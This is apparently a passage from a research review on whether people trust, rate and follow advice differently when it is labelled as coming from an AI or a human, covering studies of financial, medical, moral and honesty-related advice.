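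A better experiment would keep people accountable while varying whether they can use the advice as an excuse. All participants would face the same decisions and get the same advice, labelled as coming from a human or a machine, with the adviser's accuracy stated. They would know that a reviewer would judge their mistakes and could reduce their pay. For half of each label group, the reviewer would see only the decision. For the other half, the reviewer would also see the advice and who gave it. Before deciding, participants would learn what the reviewer would see.

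The results might look like this:

| Weight of advice (invented figures) | Reviewer sees only the decision | Reviewer also sees the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Human label | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Machine label | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Participants in both columns have the same reason to be accurate, so any general increase in care should affect them equally. Only those in the right-hand column can blame the advice if they make a mistake. In this example, being able to do so adds 0.10 to the weight of human advice and 0.03 to the weight of machine advice, so people seem to find a human adviser more useful for sharing blame. If following the machine looked more diligent, the larger increase would be in the bottom row, for machine advice. If the increases were equal, people would be using the advice as cover without caring who gave it.

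The experiment would need many participants because it compares two differences. If individual weights vary about as much as they did in the house-price experiment, researchers would need roughly 340 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.10 between the two increases. Aghazadeh and colleagues had about 50 people in each group.

This design tests whether people want to avoid blame from others. Researchers could test whether people follow advice in order to feel less responsible by removing the reviewer and keeping every decision anonymous. After a mistake, some participants would lose their own money, and others would lose the same amount of a stranger's. If the gap between the labels depended on whose money was at risk, felt responsibility would be a likely reason, since neither group would have anyone to answer to. Researchers would still have to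 check that people were equally careful with both, because some may follow any advice more readily when the money isn't theirs.

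## Does the label matter for written advice with no single right answer?

Most of the experiments described so far used short advice, such as a number or a diagnosis. Researchers could change only the label, and they usually knew whether the advice was right. Chatbots often give longer advice, such as a paragraph on how to save money or whether to forgive a friend, and there may be no correct answer to check it against.

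When written advice has no single right answer, researchers measure how people rate it, whether people say they would follow it and, occasionally, what people do. They can't tell people that the adviser is right 80% of the time, or count commission errors, because nobody can mark the advice right or wrong.

The wording can also reveal whether a person or a machine wrote the advice. Readers may not believe an "AI" label on a chatty personal anecdote, and they may guess the author if there is no label. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), mental health clinicians guessed at about chance level whether an expert or an AI had written psychological advice, but they rated a text more highly when they believed an expert wrote it. They may have credited the better texts to experts, so the belief didn't necessarily cause the higher rating. Still, an unlabelled text is not a neutral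 baseline if readers guess who wrote it.

### Financial advice in three styles

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) varied both the style and the label of advice to separate their effects in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*. Each of the 285 US participants read advice on four money problems, such as whether to pay off a debt. The researchers wrote every piece of advice in three styles, keeping the facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning the same. The AI style was impersonal and analytical, the expert style was measured and built on general principles, and the online-community style was informal and drew on the writer's experience.

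One group saw each style with its matching label ("AI Financial Assistant", "Certified Financial Planner" or "Online Community Forum"). A second group saw no labels, and a third group always saw false labels. Everyone rated the advice on ten seven-point scales.

Across the three groups, participants rated the expert style higher than the AI style on everything except how well the advice acknowledged risks (nine of ten ratings, d between 0.20 and 0.47). They found the community style easier to read than the AI style, but thought its source was less knowledgeable and were no more willing to follow its advice. The expert style still rated higher than the AI style on eight ratings when there were no labels, so labels can't explain its lead.

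The table shows how much ratings of the AI-style text rose when the researchers changed its style or added a label:

| Change to unlabelled AI-style text | Fits the situation | Overall quality | Would trust it | Would follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert style, still no label | +0.50 | +0.34 | +0.28 | +0.33 |
| Matching AI label | +0.33 | +0.30 | +0.14 | +0.23 |
| False human label | +0.35 | +0.40 | +0.28 | +0.30 |

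All four gains from the expert style were statistically significant. The only significant label effects were the two on fit and the 0.40 effect on quality.

The false human label improved ratings of the AI-style text, as Kapadia and colleagues emphasise, but the matching AI label improved them almost as much. Ratings under the two labels differed by only 0.02 to 0.14 points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. Perhaps advice seems more suited to the reader when any source is named. The gains could also be chance. Kapadia and colleagues' regressions contain 60 coefficients for the labels and their interactions with style. Five were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three.

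The researchers also suggest that an AI label makes readers more critical, because the styles differed most under that label, but the evidence is thin. In readability, for example, the expert style's lead over the AI style was slightly larger under the expert label (d = 0.57) than under the AI label (d = 0.49).

The effect of style is clearer, but it depends on how the researchers defined an AI's style. Their AI-style advice left out emotional reassurance and the word "I", both of which many chatbots use freely, so a warmer AI style might have done better. Participants also only reported what they would do in someone else's situation, with none of their own money at stake.

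### Medical answers from a doctor, a chatbot or both

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) avoided differences in style by putting every label on the same text. Participants read four exchanges from a supposed health platform, on topics such as quitting smoking and acid reflux. The label attributed the answers to a physician, an AI, or both. ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had edited them, so the label naming both was closest to the truth.

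In the first study, with 1,050 people, the AI label made the answers seem less reliable (d = 0.28) and less empathetic (d = 0.27) than the physician label, but no harder to understand. The second study, with 1,230 people in the UK, found the same pattern, and participants were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought an AI had been involved (d of at least 0.31).

Reis and colleagues found that adding a physician to the AI label did not improve the ratings. But in Yang and colleagues' bank experiments, people followed an AI's advice more when the label also named a banker. The results may differ because of who seemed to be in charge. The bank's customers read about a banker who had worked with an AI, while Reis and colleagues described an AI chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised.

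The second study also included one measure of behaviour, a button that saved a link to the platform. With the physician label, 19.3% of people pressed it, compared with 18.5% with the AI label and 22.9% with the mixed label. Neither the AI label nor the mixed label differed significantly from the physician label, though the margin of error is about five points either way. Saving a link is a poor test of whether people would follow medical advice, because someone who distrusts a chatbot may still be curious to try it.

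An AI label can lower ratings of advice even when the human it is compared with isn't an expert. In *Me vs. the machine?* (2025), participants read the same ChatGPT advice, labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or another online worker. When it was labelled as ChatGPT's, they rated it less effective, lower in quality and less authentic, and were less inclined to recommend following it. By contrast, in Logg and colleagues' experiments with numerical estimates, people relied more on the algorithm than on their peers.

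### Doubting the author but not the advice

People can think less of an AI as an author without thinking less of what it wrote. Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023), in *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, began testing this in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. They gave 1,003 Americans a short answer to a question about a problem such as global warming or pandemics. The answer came either from ChatGPT or from an interview with a human expert, and only half of the participants were told which.

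Telling readers that an AI wrote ChatGPT's text lowered the author's perceived competence from 5.35 to 4.95 on a seven-point scale. When the expert's text was labelled as an expert's, perceived competence rose from 5.32 to 5.47, though that increase could be due to chance. Disclosure did not put the AI at a similar disadvantage in ratings of the text itself or in willingness to share it. The researchers could rule out even a conventionally small effect on both measures.

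In two further studies, with 501 and 800 people, ChatGPT wrote all the advice, which covered personal goals such as saving money or exercising more. Telling people that an AI had written the advice lowered perceived competence by 0.43 and 0.30 points. It did not significantly change their intention to follow the advice, but the researchers could not rule out a small effect in either study.

That is compatible with the results of Reis and colleagues, whose participants were less willing to follow an AI. The studies also differ in that Reis and colleagues compared the AI with a physician, while Böhm and colleagues compared it with an unnamed author. Readers in the first study who saw no label leaned slightly toward thinking that a person had written the text, but they had no reason to imagine a doctor.

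It makes sense that the label affected ratings of the author more than ratings of the text, because readers can judge a text directly but have to infer its author's competence. Aydin and Malle found a similar pattern with legal advisers. The AI was as persuasive as the human, but people approved of it less.

An adviser's reputation should matter more before people have seen any advice. In a fourth study, 1,004 people read two unlabelled texts, one by ChatGPT and one by an expert, and then chose who should advise them on a new problem. Only 23% of those who weren't told which text was the AI's chose the AI, compared with 32% of those who were told just before choosing. The increase came from people who had preferred the AI's text.

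### Advice about right and wrong

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, tested moral advice in March 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Their 1,593 participants imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger, for example when hiring. An adviser told them in one line whether favouring the friend was acceptable, so writing style could not give the source away. Participants then showed on a scale from 0 to 100 how far they leaned toward the stranger. The table shows how much the adviser's verdict moved them:

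| Described source | Effect of the verdict (points) |
|---|---|
| Impartial person | 16.0 |
| Algorithm imitating impartial people | 12.8 |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 11.0 |
| Convicted criminal | 1.6 |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 17.5 |

People responded about equally to the impartial person and the algorithm that imitated impartial people, though the margin of error on the difference is about ten points either way. They ignored a convict's moral advice but followed an algorithm that imitated convicts, which Krügel and colleagues take as a sign that people trust AI too much.

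That comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers tested the convict-trained algorithm first and the human convict later, instead of assigning people at random. More men took part in the later sessions, although adjusting for sex and other characteristics barely changed the result. The labels also differ in more than the word "algorithm". A single criminal may have bad motives, whereas participants may have assumed that someone had a good reason to build a system from many criminals' judgments.

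About three-quarters of participants said they would have made the same judgment without advice, but their answers moved too much for that to be likely. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) likewise found in *The moral authority of ChatGPT* that ChatGPT's moral advice swayed people who knew it came from a chatbot, and that these people underestimated its effect.

The reasons given for moral advice may matter less than one would expect. In *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, participants accepted moral advice no more readily when it included reasons, whether it was labelled as coming from a chatbot or a human moral adviser. The researchers suggest that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, a chatbot's fluent arguments may improve its ratings without adding much to its influence.

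### Advice to lie for money

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. One in ten received a bonus that rose with the number they reported, up to £3 for a six, so participants could earn more by lying.

Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. Other participants wrote some of the texts, and GPT-J, an open-source language model trained further on such texts, wrote the rest. The researchers screened both sets for coherence and grammar. They told some readers whether a person or an AI had written their text, and told others that the two were equally likely.

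Honest reports would average 3.5. People who read no advice reported 3.98, so some were already lying. The other averages, some of them worked out from the published regression, were:

| Average reported roll | Source hidden | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| AI text encouraging dishonesty | 4.59 | 4.61 |
| Human text encouraging dishonesty | 4.58 | 4.58 |
| AI text encouraging honesty | 4.00 | 4.07 |
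| Human text encouraging honesty | 3.92 | 3.87 |

Advice to lie raised reports by about 0.6, whether a person or a machine wrote it and whether or not readers knew which. Advice to be honest had no clear effect. The margin of error on each difference between labels is about 0.3, so any one comparison could have missed a label effect half as large as the effect of advice to lie. But Leib and colleagues report that the data were at least ten times as likely under a model in which only the type of advice mattered as under any model that included its source or disclosure.

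Readers who did not know the author could not tell from the wording whether a text came from AI or a human. They correctly identified 57% of AI texts but only 43% of human texts, which means they guessed "AI" about 57% of the time for both kinds.

Participants also assigned the AI and the human adviser similar shares of responsibility for their reports (28 and 27 out of 100). In Rieger and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people held a human expert much more responsible than an AI. The human adviser here was an anonymous participant, whom people may have seen as hardly more accountable than a program.

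### A newspaper ethicist and GPT-4

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared advice from GPT-4 with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in The New York Times. The researchers used 20 published dilemmas and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would not distinguish the two. In a 2023 pilot study, a panel of academics and clergy, MBA students and members of the public rated the two sources' advice about equally useful without knowing who had written it.

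The main experiment had 642 participants in three groups:

| What participants saw | Share of choices for the AI |
|---|---|
| Dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both answers, sources disclosed | 46.8% |
| Both answers, sources hidden | 53.7% |

The increase from 27.4% to 46.8% may partly reflect a change in the question, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. The first group chose which adviser they would prefer, while the others chose which answer was more useful. A person could find GPT-4's answer more useful and still want to hear from a human, so the increase may not mean that reading good advice overcomes people's aversion to AI.

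The comparison between disclosed and hidden sources is cleaner, because both groups answered the same question about the same texts. Disclosure reduced choices of the AI by about seven points. The published ratings suggest that this shift reflected both a lower opinion of the AI's advice and a higher opinion of the expert's. Naming the sources lowered the AI's usefulness rating by about 0.15 points out of seven and raised the expert's by about 0.24. A researcher who recorded only the choices could easily attribute the whole shift to dislike of AI.

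These are opinions about what would help someone else. Nobody had to act on the advice.

### Has the penalty for an AI label shrunk?

The table separates what people thought of AI-labelled advice from what they said they would do and what they did:

| Experiment | Ratings | Stated choices or intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues, 2021 data | Not compared | AI as influential as an impartial person | Not measured |
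| Böhm and colleagues, 2023 data | Author less competent, text no worse | No clear change in intention to follow | Not measured |
| Leib and colleagues, 2023 | Similar responsibility | Not measured | Equal effect on lying |
| Reis and colleagues, 2024 | Less reliable and empathetic | Less willing to follow | Links saved about equally often |
| Meincke and colleagues, 2025 data | Less useful than the expert's | AI's answer chosen less often | Not measured |
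| Kapadia and colleagues, 2026 | No clear penalty | No clear penalty | Not measured |

One pair of results does suggest a shrinking penalty. Böhm and colleagues asked whether the author was knowledgeable as part of their competence scale, and Kapadia and colleagues asked almost the same question about the source. Disclosing the AI lowered Böhm and colleagues' competence score by 0.30 to 0.43 points in 2023, but raised Kapadia and colleagues' rating by 0.04 in 2026. By then many people had experience of AI advice, and two-thirds of the 2026 participants had used AI for their own finances. Böhm and colleagues' fourth study also shows that a good experience with an AI's text can make people more willing to choose an AI.

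But the 2026 texts were written to sound like an AI. Readers without a label may have guessed the source, so the label may have added little information. Other recent results show that the penalty has not disappeared. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, the 2026 experiment mentioned earlier, people still trusted a nurse more than an AI.

There is even less sign of change in how far advice moves people, because there was never a clear penalty for AI advice that could shrink. In 2021, an AI's moral advice was already about as influential as a person's. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) again found no meaningful difference across four studies.

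None of these studies repeated a label comparison with the same materials over several years. Böhm and colleagues came closest, with two studies in early 2023 that used the same personal goals. The drop in perceived competence was 0.43 points in the study registered in January and 0.30 in the one registered in April. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only the earlier study let participants choose their own topic. Meincke and colleagues used the same dilemmas in 2023 and 2025, but the 2023 participants never saw a label. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026), the researchers are curious whether the results would differ now.

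The simplest test would be to show Reis and colleagues' four medical exchanges, with the original labels, to a new UK sample. Readers who now use chatbots every day may recognise ChatGPT's older style and doubt the physician label. The experimenter could add answers that physicians wrote and ask everyone at the end who they think wrote what they read.
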